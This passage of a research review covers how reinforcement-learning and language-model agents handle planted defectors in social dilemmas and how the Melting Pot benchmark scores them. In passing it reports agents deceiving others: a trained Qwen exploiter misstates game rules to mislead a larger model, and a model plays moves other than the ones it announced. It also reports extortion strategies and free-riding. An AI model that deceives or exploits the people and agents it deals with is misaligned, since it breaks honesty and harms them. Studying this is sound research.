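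This makes amTFT more forgiving than tit-for-tat and easier to exploit. Over ten rounds with a constant defector, it would cooperate in rounds 1, 4, 7 and 10, earning 6 points to the defector's 26. Tit-for-tat would earn 9 to the defector's 14. Defecting against amTFT still earns the partner less than the 30 points it could have earned by cooperating throughout. But a defector that ignores this incentive can exploit amTFT again after every punishment, and Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α each time to limit the damage.

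### Results with defectors, cooperators and a learner

Lerer and Peysakhovich played 1,000 games of Coins for each pairing of four policies. The defector was the selfish policy from self-play, and the grim policy permanently punishes any unexpected move. The table shows average points per game.

| Policy | With a cooperator | With a defector | With its own kind | Cooperator's points against it | Defector's points against it |
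|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −56 | 68 | 68 | 109 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 | 65 | 32 |
| Grim | 109 | 2 | 2 | −56 | 3 |
| Always defect | 109 | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |

Against a defector, amTFT lost a quarter as many points as the unconditional cooperator did. Its partners earned about twice as much by cooperating as by defecting, so they had a strong reason to cooperate. Two amTFT agents playing together came close to full cooperation, so they seldom mistook harmless moves for defection.

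The grim policy did better than amTFT against the defector, so a test with only that bot would have ranked it higher. But it treated the cooperator the same way, earning 109 points while the cooperator got −56. By contrast, amTFT adds nothing to the total when an unexpected move gains the partner nothing.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested the policies in a version of Atari Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. Again, amTFT lost far less to a defector than an unconditional cooperator did. It is less clear that amTFT gave its partner a reason to cooperate, because their summary puts the partner's gain from cooperating at 2.5 points, while their full match results imply a gain of about zero.

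In Coins, an adaptive exploiter also trained against each of three frozen players. It learned to take every coin when its partner always cooperated, and learned the same thing more slowly when its partner always defected. When its partner was amTFT, it learned to cooperate, and both players earned more than they would have with a selfish policy in amTFT's place. This is stronger evidence of deterrence than the match with a fixed defector, because the exploiter could look for other ways to cheat.

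The amTFT agent doesn't learn during a test, so its response to the defector was set beforehand. That response comes from the switching rule, which Lerer and Peysakhovich wrote themselves. The agent didn't learn it by playing cooperatively with defectors, because the cooperative policy trained only with a cooperative partner. Selfish self-play produced both the defector and the policy that amTFT uses to punish, so the experiment doesn't show how amTFT would handle a defector with a very different style of play.

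Experience of defection mattered when Lerer and Peysakhovich tried replacing the simulations with a network trained to estimate the partner's gain directly. Cooperative players never take each other's coins, so a network trained only on their games may misjudge the actions it must detect. The estimates became good enough to maintain cooperation only after extra training in which one player mixed cooperative, selfish and random moves, and they were still less effective than simulation.

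### Inferring how cooperative a partner is

A simulation-based agent needs a working copy of the game. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, instead trained a network to recognise cooperative and selfish play from a sequence of game images. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, the partner's estimated degree of cooperation. The agent then mixes two policies of its own to match:

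π_w = w π_C + (1 − w) π_D,

where π_C is a cooperative policy, π_D is a selfish one and w is the agent's own degree of cooperation. The agent sets w slightly above its estimate for the partner. Two such agents that both start out selfish can therefore work their way up to full cooperation, while a constant defector gains little from the extra generosity.

One of their two games was Fruit Gathering, in which two players collect apples and can remove each other for 20 steps with two beam hits. The partner switched between cooperation and defection every 300 steps. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the two players together earned more than if the agent had always defected. The network became less accurate when the partner switched more often.

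Part of the delay comes from averaging. The agent moves its estimate only 2% of the way towards each new reading, to avoid reacting to errors. Even if every new reading were correct, the estimate would take about 34 steps after a switch to cover half the distance and about 114 to cover 90%. A partner that defected in short bursts could do much of its damage before the agent adjusted.

The network learned to detect defection by training on the same selfish policy that the partner later used in these tests. In Fruit Gathering, it relied mainly on how often the partner fired its beam, so it might miss a defector that did harm in some other way or mistake a harmless player that fired often for a defector.

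More recent methods leave more of the inference to the agent's main network. Weis and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a mixture of learners and randomly drawn fixed strategies, and these agents have to work out from play what kind of partner they face. The fixed strategies can include constant or near-constant defection, so a planted defector would test whether the agents recognise a familiar kind of partner. A stricter test would leave one kind of strategy out of training and then plant a partner that uses it.

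### Learned reciprocity in groups

With two players, an agent knows who defected and whom to answer. Eccles and colleagues also trained reciprocators in groups of five. One agent in each group, the "innovator", learned only from its own points. The other four, the "imitators", also received a penalty for being more or less helpful than the innovator:

r = −(N_imitator − N_innovator)².

N is a running score of how helpful a player's recent actions have been, with older actions counting for less. In one version, the designers chose the measure of helpfulness, such as the amount of waste a player removed in Clean Up. In the other, a network learned to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions raised or lowered the imitator's future points. In two-player Coins, this network gave an average value of −0.35 to taking the other player's coin, and almost exactly zero to taking one's own coin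 or none.

Reciprocity changed the innovator's behaviour as well. In a typical Clean Up episode, the innovator occasionally went to the river and several imitators followed. Both versions produced far more cleaning and higher returns than groups of selfish agents. In Coins, both also did better than selfish pairs but fell short of amTFT's nearly perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues think amTFT did better because its abrupt switch to selfish play gives a learning partner a clearer signal.

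To check whether the imitators responded to the innovator, Eccles and colleagues trained another network to predict the players' actions in Clean Up and measured how much each player influenced the others.

| Helpfulness score | Innovator's influence on imitators | Imitators' influence on innovator | Imitators' influence on each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined by designers | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
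| Learned | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The measured influence between selfish agents was 0.27. The imitators given the designers' score therefore depended heavily on the innovator, but the evidence for this is much weaker for the imitators that learned the score.

The innovator learned selfishly from the start, so the imitators encountered defection during training, but from a partner that could learn to cooperate. Eccles and colleagues did not freeze the trained imitators and test them with a player that never cleans. If such a player replaced the innovator, imitators that matched it closely would stop cleaning too, and apples would soon stop growing. This retaliation would score lower in Melting Pot than tolerating the free-rider. If the free-rider replaced an imitator instead, the others might not respond, because training never rewarded them for matching another imitator.

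In a further experiment, Eccles and colleagues took an innovator that had learned to clean alongside four imitators, placed several copies of it together and let them continue learning. The copies' contributions soon fell. The innovator had been cooperating with partners that made cooperation worthwhile, and its earlier behavior did not show how quickly it would stop without them.

### Choosing partners as a form of exclusion

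Reciprocators in Clean Up can respond to a free-rider only by doing less for everybody, but partner choice lets agents direct their response at the defector. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained selfish agents to choose partners for a prisoner's dilemma. Each round, every agent picked a partner, knowing only what each candidate had done in its last game. Two cooperators earned 3 points each, and an agent that exploited a cooperator earned 4.

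Agents paired at random learned to defect and kept defecting. Agents that could choose their partners also began by defecting, but after about 2,500 training episodes they had become better at finding cooperators and were exploiting them. After about 5,000, more agents learned to defect against exploiters, and exploitation declined. By about 10,000 episodes, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome and 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game. By 15,000, most agents were playing something like tit-for-tat.

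The 90% figure does not measure conditional cooperation, because selfish agents also have reason to prefer cooperative partners. These agents learned to seek out cooperative partners before they learned to cooperate with them. An observer also has to record what an agent does after choosing a partner to tell whether it is excluding defectors or looking for cooperators to exploit.

Exclusion was also incomplete, because a chosen agent could not refuse to play. A defector that nobody picked could still pick a cooperator, so the group needed retaliation as well. But an agent that defected against a defector looked like a defector in the next round, and others became less likely to choose it. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty and earned the most at some stages, while the retaliators protected them. This is the second-order free-rider problem again, caused here by the agents'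 short memory. If agents could see whom a player had defected against, they could distinguish punishment from exploitation.

All the defectors in this experiment were agents still learning in the group, so the others had faced plenty of defection during training. They would easily recognise a constant defector planted in the group after training from its last move. A bot that usually defected but occasionally cooperated would be a harder test, because a single cooperative move would restore its standing.

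### Frozen agents and agents that keep learning

Whether an agent learns during the test changes what the result means. Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with a "status-quo loss", an extra training term based on imagined play. The agent considers what would happen if both players repeated their last actions for another κ rounds, with κ drawn at random from 1 to 10. If r is the reward from the last round, R is the return from actual play and γ is the discount on future rewards, the imagined return is

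r(1 + γ + … + γ^(κ−1)) + γ^κ R.

An agent that has just been exploited imagines the exploitation continuing, so it defects sooner, and exploitation becomes too brief to be worth much. The agents then mostly experience either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and learn that cooperation is better. In a prisoner's dilemma where each player lost 1 point a round under mutual cooperation and 2 under mutual defection, pairs of these agents averaged −1.0, compared with −2.0 for ordinary selfish learners.

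To test whether their agents were exploitable, Badjatiya and colleagues trained one against a constant defector in a small version of Coins. The trained agent learned to defect every time, and they concluded that it could resist exploitation. But the result shows only that it could learn to resist while training with the defector, not how an agent that had already learned to cooperate with others like it would respond to one.

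They also trained an agent against a constant cooperator, and this agent also learned to defect every time. Neither result shows reciprocity, because the agents behaved the same way whether they had trained with a hostile partner or a generous one. The ordinary selfish learner that Lerer and Peysakhovich trained against fixed partners had also defected in both cases.

The two kinds of test can give very different results for an unconditional cooperator. If the experimenter freezes it and adds an agent that always defects, it keeps cooperating and earns nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. If it can learn from its own points, it will probably end up defecting and look resistant to exploitation. Freezing the agent tests the response it already has, while letting it learn tests how well its learning method adapts. An experimenter could measure both in one agent by running it frozen at first, then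 letting it learn and recording how many points it loses before its behaviour changes.

### Agents that take account of a partner's learning

If an agent's partner is also learning, the agent's actions affect both the current episode and how the partner behaves in later ones. An ordinary, or "naive", learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. A learning-aware agent trains on its total reward over many episodes, with the partner updating its policy between them, so it can learn to give up reward now if this teaches the partner to behave in ways that earn the agent more later.

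*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduced COALA-PG, a method for training such agents. The agent remembers a series of episodes, so it can see its partner's behaviour change. A naive partner learns from a batch of games played in parallel, so an action in one game can influence the partner's later behaviour in all of them. COALA-PG therefore credits each action with the rewards that follow in the same game and the rewards from later episodes across the whole batch. Earlier methods gave too much weight to the current episode, and their agents often failed to learn to influence their partners.

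In the prisoner's dilemma, learning-aware agents trained with naive partners learned to extort them. Meulemans and colleagues found that the learned policies closely resembled a known family of extortion strategies. The table gives the probability of cooperating under tit-for-tat and under one member of that family, calculated for the payoffs they used. Each player gets 1 point for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

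| Previous round | Tit-for-tat | Extortion |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 0.8 |
| Agent cooperated, partner defected | 0 | 0 |
| Agent defected, partner cooperated | 1 | 0.8 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

A partner that always cooperates with the extortioner earns 0.6 points a round on average, while the extortioner earns 1.2. A partner that always defects soon earns nothing, so cooperating is the better choice even though the extortioner takes two-thirds of the proceeds. The extortioner and tit-for-tat look the same against a constant defector after the first round, but against a constant cooperator the extortioner defects one round in five and tit-for-tat never does.

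When two learning-aware agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, they became cooperative. Each agent rewarded its partner for cooperating, and neither could extort the other as it had extorted a naive learner. Agents also learned to cooperate when their training partners included both naive and learning-aware agents. Groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other because they had no naive partners whose learning they could observe.

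Meulemans and colleagues then used CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Clean Up on a grid of 20 cells. One column is a river and another is an orchard. Players clean the river by walking over waste and harvest apples by walking over them. A new apple always appears at each step if the river is clean. The probability falls to two-thirds with one dirty cell, one-third with two, and zero with three or more. Each player can also freeze the other for five steps with a beam that works 90% of the time at close range.

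When paired with naive partners, agents trained by COALA-PG earned more than agents trained by the earlier methods. They influenced their partners to zap less and clean more, then harvested the resulting apples. The naive partners also earned more than they did with the other agents, so the exploitation left them with a smaller share of a larger harvest. When paired with each other, COALA-PG agents zapped less and divided the cleaning more evenly than the comparison agents did.

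Here the agent under test is partly a free-rider itself, and its cooperation depends on whether it can push its partner into doing the work. Meulemans and colleagues included the naive learners in training but did not plant a defector that never learns. The agent would have no reason to try to influence such a bot, because nothing it did could change the bot's later behaviour. An agent that recognised this might stop cleaning for the bot, or it might keep making sacrifices that had worked with partners that learned. The test would need to run over several episodes with the same bot, because even a frozen COALA-PG agent carries its memory between episodes and could respond differently to the first defection and the fiftieth.

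## Language-model agents facing planted defectors

Most of the agents described so far learned to cooperate in the same game they were later tested on. A language model usually has no practice at the game. Its developers have trained it on a vast amount of text and then to follow instructions, and the experimenter explains the rules in a prompt. Its cooperation may come from any of these, so an experiment with a planted defector tests the model and the prompt together.

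### What a language model brings to the game

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. They wrote the prompts in English and Vietnamese, and switching language sometimes changed behaviour as much as switching models. The games had no planted defector, so all the defection came from the models themselves. Huynh and colleagues also trained a classifier to match the models' moves to known strategies such as tit-for-tat, although unbroken cooperation would fit several of them.

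A model may also recognise the game. Textbooks discuss the prisoner's dilemma at length, so a model that punishes defection may be repeating advice from them that it would not apply in other situations. To reduce this problem, Piche and colleagues left out the game's name and labelled the moves A and B. Ong and colleagues told their model it was playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma and asked it to cooperate or defect.

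Language-model agents can also talk, so they can warn a free-rider before retaliating or persuade it to stop. But a defector can lie, so an observer has to compare what each player said with what it did.

### One exploiter in Welfare Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players use military units to capture territories called supply centres. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules so that nobody wins by conquest. Each winter, a player earns welfare points equal to its supply centres minus its units, and the game ends after a fixed number of years. A player with six centres and six units earns nothing that year. If it disbands all its units, it earns six points, but a neighbour that kept its army can then take its centres.

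Mukobi and colleagues proved that on a simplified map with at least six players, everyone can disarm in the first winter of a ten-year game without giving anybody a reason to attack. This cooperation lasts only if a potential attacker can expect the other players to rearm and seize its centres.

Six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, played the game from a prompt containing the rules, the state of the board and the other players' messages. When copies of one model filled all seven seats, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 achieved more welfare than random play, but several of the others did no better than random.

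The planted exploiter played as GPT-4 until the other players had ten or fewer units left, or until three years had passed, and then switched to a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the ordinary game of conquest. When it held more than ten centres, or two years remained, it went back to playing as GPT-4, disarmed and collected welfare points. Mukobi and colleagues had first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, but this worked much less well. Unlike a constant defector, the exploiter looks like a cooperator until its neighbours are weak.

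To measure exploitability, they compared an exploiter's points with what the tested model earned in the same seat when it filled all seven. If C is a set of exploiters, the score is

E = max over C of min over i in C of [uᵢ(exploiters in C, tested model elsewhere) − uᵢ(tested model everywhere)],

where uᵢ is player i's welfare. The score is positive if, for at least one set, every exploiter in it gained. A single exploiter was enough to profit. With two exploiters, the score fell because they had to share the captured centres and their designers had not built them to work together.

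The tested agents often left centres undefended, kept disarming next to aggressive neighbours and failed to organise a joint response. Mukobi and colleagues describe the agents' messages and reasoning as "extremely dovish and credulous". The agents kept attributing peaceful motives to exploiters long after the attacks had begun, which suggests that they misjudged the attacker rather than knowingly accepting the loss. Mukobi and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the capability to punish defectors, though failing to punish does not by itself prove inability.

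The size of the exploiters' gain is uncertain. Mukobi and colleagues played only one game for each set of exploiters and took the highest result, so a lucky game could have raised the score. For models weaker than GPT-4, some of the gain may also come from GPT-4's better play, because the exploiters played as GPT-4 for part of each game.

### A greedy newcomer in GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a common-pool resource for 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. The agents choose their catches privately each month, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses. From a full lake, the agents can take a total of 50 tons a month, or 10 each, without reducing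 the stock.

Piatti and colleagues used GPT-4o, the best model they had tried, to test whether a group could withstand a greedy newcomer. Four agents played for three months, which gave them a chance to settle on sustainable catches. A fifth, which had not seen those months, then joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. Because this planted defector was a language model following a prompt, it could change its behaviour in response to what the others said.

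A newcomer can do a lot of damage in one month. If it takes 50 tons while the other four take 10 each, only 10 tons remain, and these double to 20. Even if everybody then stops fishing, the fish stock takes three more months to recover fully. The agents can only talk to the newcomer and change their own catches, because they cannot fine it or keep it away from the lake.

The table gives averages over the fishing version and two others with the same mathematics, in which the agents share a pasture or a river.

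| Measure | No newcomer | Greedy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted all 12 months | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Months survived | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Total harvest per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Equality (100 means equal harvests) | 94.4 | 71.7 |
| Choices above the sustainable limit | 10.8% | 15.7% |

Each column covers 15 runs, so the number that lasted all 12 months fell from eight to five, which could easily be chance. The drop in equality is more striking. The newcomer's late arrival would lower equality even if it behaved well, but only to about 95 in a full-length run and about 85 in a run that ended in its first month, assuming everyone present shared the sustainable harvest equally.

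Besides being greedier than the residents, the newcomer didn't know what they had agreed. An experimenter could separate the effect of greed from the effect of not knowing the agreements by adding a newcomer that had the ordinary instructions but also hadn't seen the earlier months.

In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large harvest in its first month and then cut back. Piatti and colleagues credit the residents, who discussed the problem with it. But a selfish agent also has reason to preserve a resource that doubles every month, so the newcomer may have realised that restraint would earn it more.

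The residents' cooperation depended partly on their prompt. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes a sentence that Piatti and colleagues gave to some groups, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The warning made these groups significantly more sustainable. The newcomer experiment used the standard setup without the warning, so groups that received it might have coped better or worse.

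### Steered models against fixed opponents

Simpler opponents make it easier to see what a model is responding to. Ong and colleagues tested Mistral-Nemo, a 2024 model, against bots that always defected, always cooperated or moved at random. Making the model more agreeable raised its exploitability rate and lowered its retaliation rate. It also raised the model's median rate of forgiveness from zero to 0.75 when a random bot returned to cooperation.

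Forgiveness could not help the model in this test, because the bot moved at random and did not respond to what the model did. The payoffs were years in prison. Compared with defecting, cooperating in a round added one year to the model's sentence if the bot cooperated and two years if the bot defected, so agreeableness lengthened its sentence. When two agreeable models played each other, however, they served 60% fewer years in total than two unaltered models. That is close to the two-thirds reduction from replacing constant mutual defection with constant mutual cooperation.

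In a further experiment, the players announced a move before each round. The unaltered model played a different move from the one it had announced in a median of 70% of rounds. Increasing its agreeableness reduced this to zero against a bot designed to be altruistic and 10% against one designed to be selfish.

### Free-riding that nobody planted

Language models can also free-ride without being instructed to. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a 15-round public goods game with seven copies of the same model. Each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among that group's members.

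Agents in the sanctioning group received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from another member. The table shows six of the nine model versions tested and human results from a 2006 experiment with a similar design. An agent counted as a free-rider in a round if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

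| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |
| Humans | 18.3 | 92.9% in final rounds | 1.66 | Near zero in final rounds |

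Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length often failed to sustain cooperation, while the other models did better. They ran o1-preview only once. The tests date from early 2025, and the findings may not hold for later reasoning models.

They also found that the models preferred rewards, whereas people mostly punished. But the first three models in the table had no free-riders to punish, so their low punishment figures do not show how they would treat one. The o1-mini agents had many free-riders to punish, but they usually chose the group in which punishment was impossible.

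A planted free-rider in the sanctioning group would fill this gap. Suppose all seven agents join that group and six contribute everything. The seventh gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing, because it keeps 20 and gives up the 4.6 that its own contribution would have returned. If the other six each spent one token punishing it, it would lose 18. Rewards could also deter it, but only if free-riding made it miss out on at least 16 tokens of them, which would cost the others more than punishing it. The test would show whether models that cooperate among themselves will pay even one token to discourage a free-rider.

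*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that tried to measure skills of this kind more broadly. In the contest, 25 teams built agents around Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model. The agents acted out situations in text, and another program decided what happened. In one game, workers decided whether to strike. A worker who stayed on the job earned a wage and would still benefit if the others won a pay rise.

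As in Melting Pot, the organisers used both resident and visitor scenarios. Most background players were inclined to cooperate, but a few test scenarios included uncooperative ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average agent scored 0.43. Its expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required agents to discourage antisocial behaviour. Weakness in this skill distinguished the lowest-scoring agents.

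This result is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of a planted defector. The organisers labelled each game as a whole with the skills it required, whether or not the background players defected. The two games that required discouraging antisocial behaviour were also the only ones that required both persuasion and calculation, so agents may have struggled with that combination instead.

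### Planted cooperators in public-goods groups

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) planted cooperators instead of defectors. These "anchoring agents" contributed everything they had in every round, so any free-riding came from the language models around them.

Each group had ten players, including zero, one or two anchors. The other players all used the same model, either GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. The game tripled all contributions and shared them equally, and players carried their wealth into the next round. Without anchors, the models began by contributing about 55% of their wealth, and in the baseline condition this share fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One anchor almost stopped the decline, and two reversed it.

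The models still took advantage of the anchors. Before each decision, they predicted how much the others would contribute, and when anchors were present, they contributed less relative to these predictions. For example, if one anchor and nine models start with 10 tokens each and each model contributes half, the anchor has 16.5 tokens after one round and each model has 21.5.

Hu and colleagues then told the models that they were joining nine strangers for a single round without anchors. Earlier play with anchors had no significant overall effect on how much the models contributed. The higher contributions therefore seem to have depended on the group they were in. A planted defector might similarly lower contributions temporarily, but an experiment with anchors cannot show this.

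### Groups of hundreds

Asking a language model for every move becomes expensive in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write complete strategies, then turn them into computer programs. For each of three games, each model wrote 512 strategies for an agent that prioritised the group and 512 for one that prioritised itself. Willis and colleagues mixed the two kinds in every proportion, in groups of up to 256 agents.

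The selfish programs served as planted players because the experimenters chose how many to include. But each model determined how its selfish programs behaved, and they did not have to defect in every round. In all three games, Gemini's selfish and collective programs differed less from each other than the other two models' programs did, so the same number of selfish players does not represent the same amount of free-riding for every model.

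Programs also let researchers compile a very detailed response schedule. Willis and colleagues ran every program against all 5,461 possible histories of the other players' behaviour in a four-player, seven-round game and recorded how often it cooperated after each one.

In their public goods game, a player that keeps its contribution gains 1 point but loses its own share of what that contribution would have produced. With n players and each contribution doubled, the net gain is 1 − 2/n, which is half a point in a group of four and about 0.99 in a group of 256. Retaliation is also harder in larger groups. A player that stops contributing takes only 2/n points a round from the free-rider, so two players in a group of four, or 128 in a group of 256, would have to stop for a round to more than cancel the free-rider's gain. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round,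 so they could not target particular free-riders.

Willis and colleagues found that the models differed widely in how much welfare their programs achieved together. They also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. In larger groups, selfish programs came to dominate and welfare ended up low. The experimenters supplied some selfish programs at the start but did not set the final level of defection, since these programs spread by earning more. The models wrote their programs at low reasoning effort to save money, which may have affected their strategies.

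### Training a language model to resist exploitation

None of the experiments above trained the models to respond to defectors. Piche and colleagues did this with Qwen-2.5-7B, using a method called Advantage Alignment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action according to its advantage, or how much better things turned out for the agent than they would on average. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the partner:

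weight in round t = Aₜ + βγBₜ Σ γ^(t−k) Aₖ,

where A is the agent's advantage, B is the partner's, γ is the discount on future rewards, β sets the strength of the extra term and the sum runs over all earlier rounds k. If the agent has recently done better than average, the sum is positive, and training strengthens actions that also help the partner. If it has done worse, perhaps because the partner exploited it, the sum is negative and training favours actions that hurt the partner. The agent can therefore learn to reciprocate without a designer writing the rule, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did for amTFT.

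In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and lost only the first round to a constant defector. Piche and colleagues also used Trust-and-Split, a bargaining game in which two players divide ten coins. Each round, a game of rock-paper-scissors decides which player gets 10 points per coin and which gets 1, and each player knows only its own hand. The players exchange messages before saying how many coins they want. They earn the most in total if they tell the truth and let the player who values the coins more take them all.

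A scripted defector could not hold a conversation, so Piche and colleagues used models that had become greedy through ordinary reinforcement learning. The table below gives average points per round, with safety and incentive calculated as Lerer and Peysakhovich define them.

| Tested agent | With its own kind | With a greedy agent | Safety | Incentive for partner to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
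| Trained on both players' total reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | −1.3 | 7.1 |
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 0 | −10.0 |

Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from cooperation but lost little to greedy partners, and it was the only method whose partners earned more by cooperating. Its agents still exploited unconditional cooperators somewhat, earning 44.9 points to their 37.1. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, so these averages probably combine results from reciprocators and from agents that simply defect.

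Piche and colleagues also tried prompting an untrained model to play strategies like tit-for-tat. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in Trust-and-Split or a similar bargaining game without messages. Evidently, a model that can follow a retaliation rule in a simple game may not be able to apply it where defection is harder to recognise.

Piche and colleagues then trained adaptive exploiters against frozen models. In Trust-and-Split, a Qwen-2.5-7B exploiter began to take advantage of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025, after about 50 training steps. Sometimes it misstated the rules, claiming for example that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted this. An exploiter trained against GPT-5 nano had similar success, although they ran that experiment only once. Both target models were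 using low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have helped them catch false claims.

The exploiter learned to cooperate with a frozen Advantage Alignment agent because it could not earn more by cheating. Lerer and Peysakhovich obtained the same kind of evidence for amTFT in Coins, but here the agents negotiate in words. The new result comes from one small model family and two-player games. When Piche and colleagues applied the same training settings to Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, all three runs broke down and produced malformed output.

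## What the score in a defector test rewards

Piche and colleagues judged their agents partly by what the agents' partners earned, but Melting Pot ranks agents by focal return alone. A high focal return in a scenario with defectors shows that the agents earned a lot alongside them. Concluding that the agents handle defectors well also requires assuming that the scoring scale is sound and that the agents had no easier way to earn the points. The suite's own benchmark results give reason to doubt the scale, and a public contest in 2023 revealed several easier ways to earn points.

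### How points become a score

It makes little sense to average raw returns from different games, because a good result may be hundreds of points in one and about 20 in another. Agapiou and colleagues therefore rescale the returns in each scenario to run from 0 to 1:

score = (agent's return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return).

The return of an agent that moves at random should mark 0 on this scale, and the return of a benchmark agent trained on the test scenario itself, with the planted bots present, should mark 1. If another agent does worse than the random agent or better than the benchmark, its return sets that end of the scale instead.

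In Clean Up's scenario with three free-riders, the benchmark agent did no better than the random one. Suppose both earned 10 points, and three ordinary algorithms earned 10, 11 and 12. The algorithms' scores would be 0, 0.5 and 1, even though the best one barely beat random movement. Agapiou and colleagues warn that scores look artificially high in such cases, which also include scenarios in Commons Harvest Closed and several competitive games.

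They suggest that some bots make the task too hard for a naive learner. Clean Up probably adds another difficulty, because the benchmark agents fill all four trained positions and each trains on its own points. Selfish learners fail to cooperate in this game, so training them is a poor way to find the highest possible score.

The random agent can also be a poor choice for the bottom of the scale. In one cooking scenario, it beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of bots that could already cook. In Coins, it scored so badly that every other agent looked good by comparison.

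An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 60 coins appear, 30 of each colour, and the agent's partner is a bot that reciprocates. An agent that takes only its own colour earns 30 points. If the agent takes every coin it can and the bot does the same in return, each collects 30 coins, half of them the other's colour. The agent then gains 30 points but loses 2 for each of the 15 coins the bot took from it, so it ends with 0. A random agent collects hardly any coins, but it may take enough of the bot's by chance to keep the bot defecting. The bot then takes nearly every coin, including the agent's 30, and the random agent finishes near −60.

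On a scale from −60 to 30, the constant defector scores 0.67. If the benchmark agent had also learned to defect, nobody would have reached 30, and the defector would score 1. Agapiou and colleagues found that every algorithm they tested scored well in Coins, but when they watched the agents play, none had learned to cooperate. The raw returns would have been a better guide, because mutual defection in this game yields about zero and mutual cooperation yields a large positive number.

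### The 2023 contest

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, agents would have to cooperate to earn a high return, for example by sanctioning defectors. The contest offered $10,000 in prizes and attracted more than 600 participants. Each team submitted agents for four games: Prisoner's Dilemma Arena, Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest and Territory: Rooms. In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn reward by claiming walls. They can break through walls and permanently remove each other from the game.

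Trivedi and colleagues, who ran the contest, scored entries on a scale where 0 was the score of the worst baseline from the second release of Melting Pot and 1 was the score of the best. An entry that beat the best baseline scored above 1.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the held-out scenarios | 20 | 23 | 8 |
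| Final evaluation | 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

Teams could study the bots in the public scenarios but not in the held-out ones. During the ten-day practice phase, they saw their scores on the 12 held-out scenarios and could adjust their agents. For the final evaluation, each team chose up to three of its existing entries, and the best one counted.

Defectors played a fairly small part in the contest's scenarios. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* lists one public scenario with unconditional defectors, one with free-riders that never clean, and two with aggressive players in Territory. Most of the other 18 use cooperators, reciprocators, bots that take turns or bots that follow a planting convention. The held-out scenarios were variations on the same themes. An entry could therefore earn a good average score while coping badly with defectors.

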